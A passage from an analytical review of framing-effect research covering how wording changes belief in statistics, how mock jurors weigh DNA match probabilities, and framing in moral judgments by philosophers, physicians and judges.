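Koch, Peter and Obermaier (2013), in *Optimisten glaubt man nicht* ("Nobody believes optimists"), repeated the experiment with new material. They asked 204 students from southern Germany to rate the accuracy of eight statistics about health in Hamburg, a distant city the students probably knew little about. On a five-point scale, the negative wordings averaged 3.36 and the positive ones 2.84, a *d* of about 1.0. Ratings differed in the expected direction for six of the eight statements, and significantly for five of those six.

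In a second experiment, 980 people read an invented interview in which a health spokesman quoted eight statistics. Readers rated the statistics' credibility at 3.51 out of 5 when all eight were framed negatively and 3.10 when all were framed positively (*d* of about 0.5). They also trusted the spokesman more in the negative version, though they did not think him more competent. Koch and colleagues had replaced the two statements that failed in the first experiment, which may have made the effect easier to find.

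They suggest that people associate positive claims with advertising and suspect the speaker of trying to persuade them. Readers of the positive interview did report more of this suspicion, but it explained only a small part of the loss of credibility. To the extent that suspicion explains the effect, readers can infer something about the speaker's motives from the wording, and some distrust of a politician who mentions only good news is reasonable. But Hilbig found the effect with isolated statements that had no speaker.

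### New statements, opposite result

Jaffé and Greifeneder wrote eight true statements about women in German-speaking countries and expected to find the same effect as Hilbig. Each of 182 students read either all the negative wordings or all the positive ones. The students called 50 percent of the negative statements true and 56 percent of the positive ones. The difference was significant (*p* = .023, *d* = 0.33) but in the opposite direction to Hilbig's.

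The table shows the eight negative statements. The "expected" column gives the average estimate from a separate group of students, and the last two columns show how many people answered "true" to each wording.

| Negative wording | Expected | "True", negative | "True", positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% die from cardiovascular disease | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| 61% are dissatisfied with their looks | 54% | 62% | 67% |
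| 30% text while driving | 36% | 48% | 62% |
| 35% of those aged 18–25 binge-drink | 16% | 19% | 62% |
| 7% rate their health as bad or very bad | 20% | 57% | 35% |
| 5% have burnout | 19% | 62% | 56% |
| 7% of working women take antidepressants | 23% | 51% | 56% |
| 26% of single mothers depend on welfare | 31% | 74% | 42% |

The 6-point average combines much larger effects in opposite directions. With about 90 people per wording, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 15 points, but four of the eight pairs have gaps larger than that. Two favour the positive wording by more than 40 points, and two favour the negative wording by 22 and 32 points.

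Some of the pairs are not exactly equivalent. The positive version of the binge-drinking statement said that the other 65 percent drink only moderately, which leaves out women who don't drink at all. The positive version of the health statement said that the other 93 percent are in good or very good health, which leaves out anyone in between. These loose pairs don't explain the reversal, because it also appears in four pairs (cardiovascular disease, texting, burnout and antidepressants) where the positive version simply says that the rest don't do or have the thing in question. On average, 47 percent of students believed the negative versions of those four, and about 60 percent believed the positive versions.

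### Figures lower than people expected

Jaffé and Greifeneder noticed that some of the negative statements that did well had pleasantly surprised them, so they asked 81 other students to estimate the percentages, again with either the negative or the positive wording.

The negative wording had been judged truer for the three statements about bad health, burnout and welfare. In each case, the negative figure was lower than students expected and the positive figure was higher. Whenever the negative figure was higher than expected, the positive wording was judged truer. The statements about texting and antidepressants don't fit, because their negative figures were also lower than expected but the negative wording wasn't judged truer. The pattern holds for six of the eight pairs, although Jaffé and Greifeneder found it in the same data.

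The estimates depended on the wording. Students asked how many women die from cardiovascular disease said 23 percent on average, while those asked how many do not said 60 percent, which adds up to 83 or 84 percent. The two estimates added up to less than 100 percent for every pair, and the average total was about 89 percent.

To test the pattern, Jaffé and Greifeneder set each negative figure 13.5 points below what students had expected and adjusted the positive figure so that the two still added up to 100. The first statement, for example, became that 10 percent die from cardiovascular disease or that 90 percent do not. This time, the 114 new participants accepted more of the negative statements than the positive ones as true (55 versus 43 percent, *d* = 0.61).

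This *d* is not comparable to the similar value of 0.60 for the disease problem in Many Labs, because Jaffé and Greifeneder averaged each person's answers over eight statements, which removes much of the random variation and makes *d* larger. A gap between 55 and 43 percent in single answers corresponds to a *d* of only about 0.27. The same caution applies to the *d* of 1.0 from Koch and colleagues' first experiment.

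People may have accepted the negative statements more often than the positive ones mainly because the positive ones had become harder to believe. Compared with the first experiment, acceptance of the negative statements rose by 5 points, while acceptance of the positive ones fell by 13. The new positive figures were about 25 points higher than people expected on average, which may explain the drop. The comparison between experiments is rough because the participants differed.

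The last experiment, with 234 people online, separated the two. It set each figure one standard deviation below or above what students had expected for that wording. The positive and negative figures therefore no longer matched, and the useful comparison is within each row.

| Wording | Figure below expectation | Figure above expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 57% said "true" | 45% said "true" |
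| Positive | 54% said "true" | 55% said "true" |

People were more likely to believe a negative statement when its figure was lower than they expected, but expectations made no difference to whether they believed positive statements. Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest that people like to believe good news, such as a low figure for something bad. But a high figure for something good is also good news, and it did not make people more likely to believe the statement.

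The lower-bound reading could explain both rows of the table, though this is speculation. If people take "31 percent are dissatisfied" to mean at least 31 percent, someone who expects 54 percent should call it true. A low figure in a negative statement is then both good news and easy to accept as a minimum. In a positive statement, it is still easy to accept but is bad news, so the two influences could cancel out. Researchers could test this by adding "exactly" to the statements.

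### Near and far

Another possibility is that negative wording makes a statistic seem more true mainly when it describes something close to the reader. Construal level theory implies that people give more weight to positive information when they think about something distant. Jaffé and Greifeneder, in *Negative Is True Here and Now* (2020), tested this by varying the place described but not the time, although the theory treats both kinds of distance the same way.

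Their first experiment used 20 of Hilbig's own statements, slightly adjusted. Ten were about Germany and ten about faraway countries such as Peru and Ghana. Fifty-eight people in German-speaking online groups took part. They called 56 percent of the negative statements true and 44 percent of the positive ones, so Hilbig's effect replicated. It was no different for faraway countries than for Germany. Even here, though, people judged the negative wording true more often for only 11 of the 20 statements. They judged the positive wording true more often for eight, and one was tied.

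The second experiment, with 81 people, reused five German statements that had shown the effect and five foreign ones that had not. People found the negative wording more believable than the positive wording for Germany (55 against 33 percent) and less believable for the foreign countries (45 against 57 percent). Because the researchers had picked the statements to fit this pattern, the result is weak evidence for it.

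The third experiment was much better designed. Jaffé and Greifeneder registered the plan with a journal in advance and wrote 56 new statements that were roughly true of both Germany and Ireland. Each of 134 people living in Germany read all 56 statements about one of the two countries, half worded negatively and half positively. The negative figures were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. In the previous experiment, nine of the ten negative figures had been smaller than their positive counterparts, so people might have been reacting to small numbers instead of negative wording.

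With these changes, the overall effect disappeared. People accepted 61 percent of the negative statements and 62 percent of the positive ones. The margin of error is about 6 points in either direction when the analysis allows the effect to differ between statements, which rules out a gap as large as the 12 points found with Hilbig's statements.

Distance made some difference. People accepted 65 percent of the negative statements and 62 percent of the positive ones about Germany, compared with 58 and 62 percent about Ireland. The gap between negative and positive statements differed significantly between the countries (*p* = .028), but neither country's gap was significant in the analysis that allowed for differences between statements. Jaffé and Greifeneder acknowledge that Germans may also simply think well of Ireland.

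Koch and colleagues had also balanced large and small percentages, and they found a large effect, so the original effect may not have come from small numbers.

### "Dissatisfied" and "not satisfied"

A statement can be negative because it is about something bad ("61 percent are dissatisfied with their appearance") or because it contains a negation ("61 percent are not satisfied"). Jaffé and Greifeneder separated the two in five studies, published as *Negative or Negated, Thus True?* (2021). They found some evidence that each makes people more likely to believe a statement, but negation had the more consistent effect.

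The proposed explanation is that a negation covers more cases. *Negated and thus true?* (Kern, 2022), a University of Basel article, describes follow-up tests in which participants read about people who were satisfied with their looks to varying degrees. Participants tended to match the negated statement to people who were only partly or sometimes satisfied. "Not satisfied" therefore includes people in the middle, whom "dissatisfied" may leave out.

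If so, the two sentences mean different things, and a careful reader could reasonably believe one and doubt the other. But covering more cases doesn't always make a statement more believable. If 61 percent means exactly 61 percent, including the people in the middle could make the figure too low. Including them makes the statement more believable if readers take 61 percent as a minimum, or if they would otherwise have thought the figure too high.

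Negation probably did not cause the reversal in the 2019 experiment either. Five of the eight positive statements contained a "not", but the positive wording did better by less in those five pairs (about 4 points) than in the other three (about 9 points).

### The Swedish survey

In the largest test, *Trusting the Facts*, Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) showed 2,909 members of a Swedish survey panel 15 true statistics about climate change, vaccines and immigration. They randomly assigned each person a positive or negative wording of each statistic. For example, people read either that about 25 percent of species are threatened with extinction or that about 75 percent are not.

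Participants rated how credible, trustworthy and correct each statistic was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative wordings scored about 0.10 higher. That difference is roughly 0.4 standard deviations of a single rating. It isn't inflated by averaging over statements, as the *d* values from the smaller experiments are.

The survey also tested one proposed explanation, that people may have learned to associate negative claims with reliable sources because news is mostly negative and many people trust it. Lindgren and colleagues describe a 2017 study that fits this explanation. In it, people tended to guess that negative statements came from news reports and positive ones from political speeches. If people use negative wording to judge how reliable an unknown source is, the wording should matter less once they are told that the source is the news media.

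The gap was nearly the same for people who saw no source (0.11) and those who read that the statistics came from news media (0.10). This held regardless of how much people trusted the media. The test was fairly weak because the survey named no particular newspaper or broadcaster, but its result gives the explanation little support.

Prior opinions mattered much more. Lindgren and colleagues had asked participants beforehand for their views on all three topics. The gap was 0.19 among people whose views fitted the negative wording, such as vaccine sceptics reading about a vaccine's failures, and 0.02 among those whose views fitted the positive wording.

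They attribute this to a preference for information that confirms existing beliefs. Expectations could produce the same pattern, since a vaccine sceptic probably expects a high failure rate and may find the stated figure surprisingly low. The survey included no question about what figures people expected, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Can the direction be predicted?

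The table lists the experiments that compared equivalent wordings, leaving out the one with hand-picked statements.

| Experiment | People | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, single statements | 204 | 3.36 of 5 | 2.84 of 5 |
| Koch and colleagues, interview | 980 | 3.51 of 5 | 3.10 of 5 |
| Jaffé and Greifeneder, new statements | 182 | 50% | 56% |
| Jaffé and Greifeneder, lowered figures | 114 | 55% | 43% |
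| Jaffé and Greifeneder, Hilbig's statements | 58 | 56% | 44% |
| Jaffé and Greifeneder, 56 balanced statements | 134 | 61% | 62% |
| Lindgren and colleagues | 2,909 | about 0.10 higher on a 0–1 scale | |

Wording clearly affects whether people believe a statistic, but it is harder to predict which wording they will believe more. The negative wording has more often been the more believed one, including in the largest study, so it is the better guess for a new statistic. That guess is unreliable, though, because the effect varies so much from one statement to the next.

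The experiment with Hilbig's statements gives a rough idea of how much the effect varies between statements. The average gap was 12 points in favour of the negative wording, and the gaps for individual statements had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13, which leaves real differences between statements with a standard deviation of about 16. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of them would favour the positive wording, even in a set of statements that replicated the effect.

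The Swedish survey can't settle this, despite its size. Its analysis allows the effect of wording to differ between people but not between statements. The estimate of 0.10 is therefore precise for the 15 statements tested, but it is much weaker evidence about other statements.

People are also more likely to believe comparisons that say "more than" than equivalent ones that say "less than", but *More is easier* reports that this does not hold for every set of statements either. Where it held, people also read the "more than" versions faster, and in a set where it did not, reading times hardly differed. Hilbig had similarly suggested that negative wordings are easier to process, so reading times might help predict which wording people will believe.

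People's expectations and existing opinions are more promising guides to which wording they will believe than whether the wording is negative. Researchers have not yet properly tested either as a predictor, which would mean measuring expectations for a large new set of statements, predicting the more convincing wording of each, and counting how often the predictions are right. But someone who only wants to be believed doesn't need a theory, because they can try both wordings on a sample of listeners and use the more convincing one.

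## DNA match statistics in front of mock jurors

In the experiments on truth judgments, participants only had to say whether they believed a figure. Jurors usually accept a DNA statistic and then have to work out what follows from it, so the wording can affect their inference as well as their belief.

### What a match probability means

When a laboratory finds that a suspect's DNA profile matches blood from a crime scene, an expert usually tells the jury the random match probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen, unrelated person would have the same profile.

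Koehler (1996), in *On Conveying the Probative Value of DNA Evidence*, distinguishes the chance that a particular stranger has a DNA profile from the chance that anyone else has it. If one person in a billion has the profile, the chance that a particular stranger has it is one in a billion. But the chance that at least one of the 5.5 billion other people on earth has it is 99.6 percent.

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the random match probability for the chance that the suspect is innocent. Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, compare it to reasoning that if 99 percent of Peruvians speak Spanish, 99 percent of Spanish speakers must be Peruvian. The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite mistake of treating the match as worthless because some other people would match too.

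### Koehler's two wordings

In the 1990s Jonathan Koehler, who studies decision-making and was a consultant to the defence in the O. J. Simpson trial, gave mock jurors a criminal case in which only the sentence about the DNA match varied. One group read that the suspect had a 0.1 percent chance of matching by coincidence. Another read that one person in 1,000 would also match. Other versions used much rarer profiles, down to one in a billion.

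*Conviction or Acquittal?* (1998), a university press release on Newswise, reports that most jurors who read about the suspect's chance thought he was at least 99 percent likely to be the source of the blood. Many of those who read about other people put the likelihood below 1 percent. Times Higher Education reported that 56 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second thought the suspect was 99 percent likely to be the source. That 46-point gap would be nearly as large as the one in the original disease problem. However, the magazine garbled the match statistics, pairing 0.01 percent with one in a billion, so its other figures may also be unreliable.

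Koehler published work on these wordings in 2001. Thompson and Newman (2015) summarise the finding in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*: people give significantly less weight to a match when the wording makes it easier to imagine that somebody else could match. The press figures are about who left the blood, and a juror can become less sure of that without changing their verdict.

### Why both wordings imply the same update

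Suppose the laboratory makes no mistakes and the blood came from either the suspect or one of 10,000 other men in a town. Suppose also that the evidence other than DNA makes the suspect 200 times as likely to be the source as any one of those men. Before the DNA test, the odds that he is the source are therefore 200 to 10,000, or 1 to 50.

A juror who hears that the suspect had a 0.1 percent chance of matching by coincidence can use Bayes's rule:

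odds after the match = odds before the match / random match probability

This gives (1/50) / 0.001 = 20, or odds of 20 to 1. The suspect is about 95 percent likely to be the source.

A juror who hears that one man in 1,000 would also match can reach the same odds by counting. About 10 of the other 10,000 men match, and the test rules out the rest. The suspect is still 200 times as likely as any one of those 10, so the odds are 200 to 10, or 20 to 1.

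Someone who committed the prosecutor's fallacy would arrive at 99.9 percent. Someone who counted 11 matching men and ignored the other evidence would arrive at 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

The difference between Koehler's groups shows that wording mattered, but not which group was closer to the truth. That depends on the other evidence in the case. With a one-in-1,000 match, a juror who already thought the suspect 9 percent likely to be the source should now be 99 percent sure. But if nothing else distinguished the suspect from 100,000 other people, the correct answer would be just below 1 percent.

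### Are the two statements equivalent?

Koehler's two sentences gave equal rates, but one gave a percentage and was about the suspect, while the other gave a frequency and was about other people. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

The sentences can also differ in meaning, because they are equivalent only if the other possible sources are unrelated to the suspect and the rate comes from the right population. If the real culprit might be the suspect's brother, for example, the suspect's chance of matching by coincidence is much higher than the population rate. This is clearest with mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers, so brothers normally have the same type.

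Information leakage could also play a part, since jurors might take an expert's mention of other people who would match as a hint that one of them did it. In a real trial, though, each side has an obvious reason to choose the wording that helps it, so jurors who know which side called the expert should learn little more from the wording.

### Exemplar cueing

In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, Koehler and Macchi (2004) proposed that people give more weight to an unlikely event when they can easily imagine examples of it. They call this exemplar cueing. In a DNA case, the exemplars are other people whose DNA would match.

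According to the theory, a statistic brings exemplars to mind only when the sentence presenting it is about a group rather than one person, and the size of the group multiplied by the match rate is greater than one. In the first experiment, mock jurors read about a murder in which the match rate was one in 100,000. The sentence presenting the rate was about either the suspect or the people in the town where investigators thought the murderer lived. The theory's predictions, shown in the table, are the same whether the rate appears as "0.001%" or "1 in 100,000".

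| Sentence about | Town of 500 | City of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | No exemplars | No exemplars |
| People in the town or city | No exemplars (0.005 matches expected) | Exemplars (50 matches expected) |

The evidence should therefore be less convincing only in the bottom right-hand cell. Koehler and Macchi write in *Comments on "Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries"* (2009) that the results fitted these predictions. Frequencies also made the evidence somewhat less convincing than percentages. This difference was not significant (*p* = .077), but it was too close to the usual threshold to show that the number format makes no difference.

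The size of the place should matter under either wording, because a larger population contains more possible culprits. With no other evidence, the suspect would be about 99.5 percent likely to be the source in the town and 2 percent likely in the city. All the jurors had read the population size. If the theory is right, they tend to neglect it when the sentence is about the suspect and use it when the sentence is about the population, so the wording that helps the defence may produce the better judgment.

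In a second comparison, which comes closer to pure equivalence, Koehler and Macchi described the same rate as either "0.1 out of 100" or "1 out of 1,000". A tenth of a matching person is hard to picture, and jurors found the evidence significantly more convincing when the rate was given as 0.1 out of 100. Both versions are frequencies, so a preference for percentages or frequencies can't explain the difference.

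#### A dispute about lotteries

Newell, Mitchell and Hayes (2008), in *Getting Scarred and Winning Lotteries*, tested the theory on other unlikely events, such as winning a lottery or being scarred by laser surgery. In one scenario, each ticket had a 1 percent chance of winning, and the lottery sold either 50 or 5,000 tickets a day. The small lottery would produce an average of 0.5 winning tickets a day and the large one 50, so Newell and colleagues expected only the large one to cue exemplars. Across three experiments, they found strong effects of using frequencies instead of percentages but only limited support for exemplar cueing.

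Koehler and Macchi replied that a sentence about "you" buying a ticket is about one person, so it shouldn't cue exemplars however many tickets the lottery sells. They added that a 1 percent chance is probably too high for the theory, which concerns events so rare that people would otherwise ignore them.

Koehler and Macchi are right that the lottery didn't meet their rule. But frequencies still had an effect in sentences that were arguably all about one person, so some of the gap in Koehler's original experiments could have come from the number format. They accept that frequencies may sometimes help people imagine exemplars.

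### Later tests of the wording

The closest later test used 200 university students, who each read one of five murder scenarios. They were more likely to convict after reading a 0.1 percent probability focused on the defendant than after reading a one-in-1,000 frequency focused on a wider group, which agrees with Koehler's result and extends it to verdicts. Convictions were least likely in the scenario with no DNA evidence. But if the groups were equal, each had only 40 people, so the margin of error for a difference between two of them could be as much as 22 percentage points. The comparison also changed both the number format and the focus, so their effects can't be separated.

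Thompson and Schumann (1987) found a similar effect in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*. They gave undergraduates the rate of a matching characteristic as either a conditional probability or a percentage of people. The conditional probability led to more errors that favoured the prosecution.

Cowley (2017), in *'The Innocent v The Fickle Few'*, tried a much smaller change, adding the word "nonetheless" to a sentence about the chance that the suspect would match. Half of the 64 participants also learned that somebody had used the suspect's debit card across town at the time of the robbery. The table shows the percentage who chose "guilty". The 19 percent figure is calculated from the other three and the overall rate.

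| Other evidence | Without "nonetheless" | With "nonetheless" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 69 |
| Debit card record | 50 | 19 |

Cowley reports significantly fewer guilty verdicts when the sentence included the extra word. But in these figures the rate was 56 percent without the word and 44 percent with it, which is not a significant difference in a sample of 64. The article seems to have swapped this comparison with the one for the debit card, which did make a significant difference. Among people given the card record, guilty verdicts fell from 50 percent without the word to 19 percent with it. The word may have made them take the record more seriously, but there were 16 people per group. The experiment is also a poor test of exemplar cueing, because both sentences were about the suspect.

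In *Yusuf Aytugrul v The Queen* (2012), the High Court of Australia ruled that the percentage of people a DNA test would exclude is admissible when the jury also hears the equivalent frequency and an explanation of how the two are related. At the murder trial, an expert had testified that about one person in 1,600 would match a hair found on the victim, and also that the test would exclude 99.9 percent of people. The second figure was rounded down from 99.94 percent, which slightly favoured the defendant because 99.9 percent implies that one person in 1,000 would match.

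*Probabilistic DNA Evidence* (Ritchie, 2015) compared the two forms in an online experiment with 258 Australians eligible for jury duty. People were more likely to convict after reading the exclusion percentage, but the difference was only sometimes significant. We can't tell from the results whether the court's remedy works, because the jury in the murder trial had heard both forms.

### Do jurors give a match too little weight?

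Many earlier experiments found that jurors give match evidence less weight than Bayes's rule requires. Nance and Morris (2005), in *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, confirmed this in a large study of people from an Illinois jury pool, using a match probability of one in 40,000. They also found that some ways of presenting and explaining the probability reduced this underweighting without encouraging the prosecutor's fallacy. This supports Koehler's view that presentation matters, but explanations add content, so the improvement is not purely an equivalence framing effect.

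Thompson and Newman obtained a different result with 541 people recruited online. Each read an expert's account of a DNA match or a shoeprint match in one of three formats:

- a random match probability
- a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the match is if the two items have the same source and if they don't
- a verbal equivalent, such as "strong support"

If the laboratory makes no mistakes, a random match probability of one in 1,000 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, so these two formats can be equivalent. The verbal format is not equivalent to either, because evidence that differs in strength by a factor of 100 can get the same label. On the British scale that Thompson and Newman describe, "very strong" support covers likelihood ratios from 10,000 to a million.

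Stronger DNA evidence affected verdicts in all three formats, but stronger shoeprint evidence did so only when the expert gave a random match probability. So the effect of a format can depend on the kind of evidence, perhaps because people already have firm beliefs about DNA and know much less about shoeprints.

People also gave the DNA evidence roughly the weight that Bayes's rule required, but they undervalued the shoeprints. The model used each participant's own estimates of the chance of a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up. Thompson and Newman cite a 2013 paper by Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, which suggested that earlier studies may have overstated how much people undervalued the evidence, because their models left out some sources of uncertainty and their response scales limited how far people could change their answers. That could explain some of the disagreement with Nance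 and Morris, but the studies also differed in their populations and match statistics.

### When jurors hear both wordings

Most of these experiments used short written cases without group discussion. Kaye and colleagues came closer to a real trial by showing a 70-minute video of a robbery trial to 480 people who had answered jury summonses in Delaware, and having them deliberate in 60 juries of eight.

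The prosecution's expert testified that one white man in 5,072 would match hairs from the robber's sweatshirt, so the test would exclude 99.98 percent of white men. Under cross-examination, he agreed that this left six white men in the area as possible sources, which is the same statistic in different words. The defence expert disagreed about the evidence itself, arguing that the calculation should include near matches, which raised the number to 57.

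Errors favouring the defence were more common than errors favouring the prosecution, and the 99.98 percent figure did not overwhelm the jurors. The experiment doesn't show how much the wording contributed, because all the jurors saw the same trial. That trial was also designed so that the defence lawyer explicitly argued the defence attorney's fallacy, while the prosecution avoided suggesting the prosecutor's fallacy.

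## Moral verdicts and the judgments of experts

A juror who decides that the suspect left the blood is either right or wrong. Errors in moral judgment are harder to define, but framing offers a partial test for them. If someone approves of an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, the two judgments can't both be correct, even if nobody knows which is mistaken.

Some philosophers use this test against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding certain moral beliefs without a supporting argument. Intuitionists typically say that such beliefs come from a reliable process. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and other critics reply that a process isn't reliable if its results depend on wording. The strength of that reply depends on the size of the effects. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this in *Valence framing effects on moral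 judgments* by pooling 109 articles, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

### How much wording changes moral judgments

The experiments described the same options either by their good outcomes or by their bad ones. One of the dilemmas is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will hit one. A simple version of the two wordings looks like this:

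| Wording | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | Five people are saved | One person is saved |
| Killing | One person is killed | Five people are killed |

Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that more people agreed to act when the options were about saving.

When each participant saw only one wording, the average effect across the pooled experiments was *d* = 0.50 (95 percent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). When participants saw both, it was 0.67, but this doesn't mean that seeing both made people more susceptible. The second figure is the average change between a person's two answers divided by the standard deviation of those changes, not of the answers themselves. If people's two answers are closely related, that standard deviation is small, and the same shift gives a larger *d*.

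McDonald and colleagues then checked whether the between-subjects effect depended on the type of scenario or participant.

| Comparison | *d* | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem against all other scenarios | 0.55 and 0.46 | Yes (*p* = .018) |
| Original disease problem against modified versions of it | 0.54 and 0.53 | No |
| Lives at risk against no lives at risk | 0.51 and 0.43 | No |
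| Students against other people | 0.52 and 0.46 | No |
| In person against online | 0.50 and 0.50 | No |

The first two rows suggest that the effect is weaker outside the disease problem. Of the 243 effect sizes in these comparisons, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from modified versions, and only 36 from other scenarios. If the 127 effect sizes from outside the original problem average 0.46, and the 91 from modified versions average 0.53, the remaining 36 must average about 0.28. This estimate is rough because it weights every result equally, but it means that the headline figure of 0.50 is weak evidence about moral dilemmas in general.

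The disease problem also may not measure moral judgment. It asks which programme people would favour, and someone could favour one while thinking both are morally acceptable. McDonald and colleagues excluded studies that asked only for a choice or a preference, but they counted the disease problem because the decision affects other people's lives.

#### Correcting for unpublished studies

The pool showed clear signs of publication bias. Results from small studies are less precise, so they should scatter widely on both sides of the average. But few small studies in this pool reported weak effects, and many results lay just past the threshold for significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical studies until the scatter is symmetrical. Adding 93 such studies lowered the average to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

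The estimate of 0.22 is probably too low, at least for the disease problem. The first Many Labs project, which had no publication bias, found an effect of 0.60 for that problem, which supplies nearly half of this pool. Trim-and-fill treats the whole imbalance as a sign of missing studies, but an imbalance can also appear if small studies tend to use stronger materials. This report has no comparable multi-laboratory figure for the other 36 results, and 0.22 may well be closer to the truth for them.

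#### Were the descriptions equivalent?

To be included, a scenario had to have the same expected value in both wordings. This rules out pairs with different numbers of victims, but two wordings can meet the condition and still give people different information. The original disease problem meets it, although unequal information seems to account for 60 to 70 percent of its framing effect.

The trolley wordings above are similarly incomplete because each option mentions only one of the two groups of people, though readers can infer the rest from the description of the tracks. Strictly equivalent descriptions would state what happens to all six people under both options, and the meta-analysis has no separate estimate for experiments that did this. Its figure of 0.50 is therefore an upper estimate of how far people violate description invariance in such cases.

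#### How many people change their minds

An earlier meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2016) concluded that about 80 percent of moral intuitions don't change with the frame. McDonald and colleagues object that this figure comes from subtracting one group's percentage from another's. As with the disease problem, switches in opposite directions cancel out, so far more than 20 percent of people could switch even if the gap between groups is only 20 points. The philosopher Joshua May has similarly argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments and only in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) reply in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, where they dispute his estimates and argue that the effects would be a problem even if those estimates were correct.

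That last claim depends on the stakes. An error rate that is harmless in a thought experiment may be unacceptable in a hospital or a court, where the people who decide usually have years of training.

### Philosophers who knew about framing

If training in reasoning protects people from framing effects, professional philosophers should be among the least susceptible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

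Each participant read two problems modelled on the disease problem, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One problem described people being saved and the other described people dying. The table shows the percentage who chose the gamble in the problem they read first.

| Group | "Saved" | "Die" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32 | 79 | 47 |
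| Other academics | 43 | 83 | 40 |

The framing effect did not differ significantly between philosophers and other academics, and the sample was large enough for that result to be informative. The reported confidence interval puts the philosophers' odds ratio between about 25 percent smaller and twice as large as that of the other academics. Philosophical training may reduce the effect a little or not at all, but it did not come close to removing it.

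Half the participants were also told to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and "different ways of describing the case". They took a median of 77 seconds over the first of these problems, compared with 45 for the others, but the framing effect was no smaller. The intervention was fairly mild, since half a minute of extra thought is much less than a philosopher would give to a paper or a judge to a ruling. But the instructions nearly told people what the experiment was about.

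#### Specialists

About 62 percent of the philosophers said they were familiar with framing effects and loss aversion, and 13 percent, or roughly 65 people, claimed expertise in them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that either group was less susceptible. But the evidence on the experts is weak. Comparisons between subgroups of philosophers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if one group's odds ratio was about three to five times the other's. If expertise had halved the odds ratio, Schwitzgebel and Cushman would probably have missed it.

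Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being less susceptible to a related problem, the effect of question order. Participants judged two trolley cases, one in which somebody flips a switch and another in which somebody pushes or drops a person into the trolley's path. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 percent gave both cases the same rating when the switch case came first, compared with 56 percent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent. The order effect was therefore larger among the specialists, though the difference between the groups wasn't quite significant (*p* = .06).

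#### Were the philosophers being reasonable?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman give two reasons to doubt that the lower-bound reading explains the effect. Experts presumably know that the numbers in these problems are exact, so they should have shown a smaller effect. And if the wording changed what people took the numbers to mean, it should have had the same effect on both problems, but answers to the second moved towards those given under the opposite wording.

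The second reason is weaker than it looks, because someone who has just chosen the gamble may choose it again to be consistent, however they read the numbers. The first reason is better, but it doesn't address the other difference between the frames. The sure option still left out half of the outcome, so some of the philosophers' 47 points probably came from unequal information.

Philosophers who saw both wordings tended to choose consistently, but the wording they saw first influenced both choices, so they did not settle on one considered answer.

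Experts other than philosophers also do badly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which Reyna and colleagues found larger framing effects among intelligence analysts than among college students. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people rely more on the gist of a problem as they gain experience. But Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

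### Physicians choosing a treatment

In the lung cancer experiment described at the start, McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with various chronic conditions to imagine they had lung cancer. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the outcomes were given as the probability of living instead of dying. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

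The sample of physicians is large, so this is good evidence that medical training doesn't remove the framing effect. How the result applies to a consultation is less clear, because the physicians were choosing for themselves, not advising someone else. McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the treatments were named and whether people saw life expectancy or survival probabilities. Those changes affected choices too, but they gave people different information, so they aren't equivalence framing.

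The direction of the effect is easy to get wrong. Positive wording makes people avoid the gamble in the disease problem, but here it makes them more likely to choose surgery, the option with an immediate risk of death. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) reverse the effect at one point in *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, citing the experiment as evidence that doctors prefer riskier procedures when they read about the potential loss of life.

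### Judges and a settlement offer

Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor, and Andrew Wistrich, a magistrate judge, have spent years giving hypothetical cases to judges at training conferences. In a study published in 2001 with Chris Guthrie, they tested 167 US magistrate judges, who often help parties negotiate settlements. In one problem, about a copyright dispute, the plaintiff had a 50 percent chance of winning $200,000 at trial, and going to trial would cost each side $50,000 in legal fees.

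Half the judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 from the defendant. A trial was worth $50,000 to the plaintiff on average (half of $200,000, minus the fees), so settling was $10,000 better. The other judges considered whether the defendant should pay $140,000 to settle. A trial would cost the defendant $150,000 on average, so settling was again $10,000 better. Rachlinski and Wistrich report that 40 percent of the judges who considered the plaintiff's choice favoured settling, compared with 25 percent of those who considered the defendant's.

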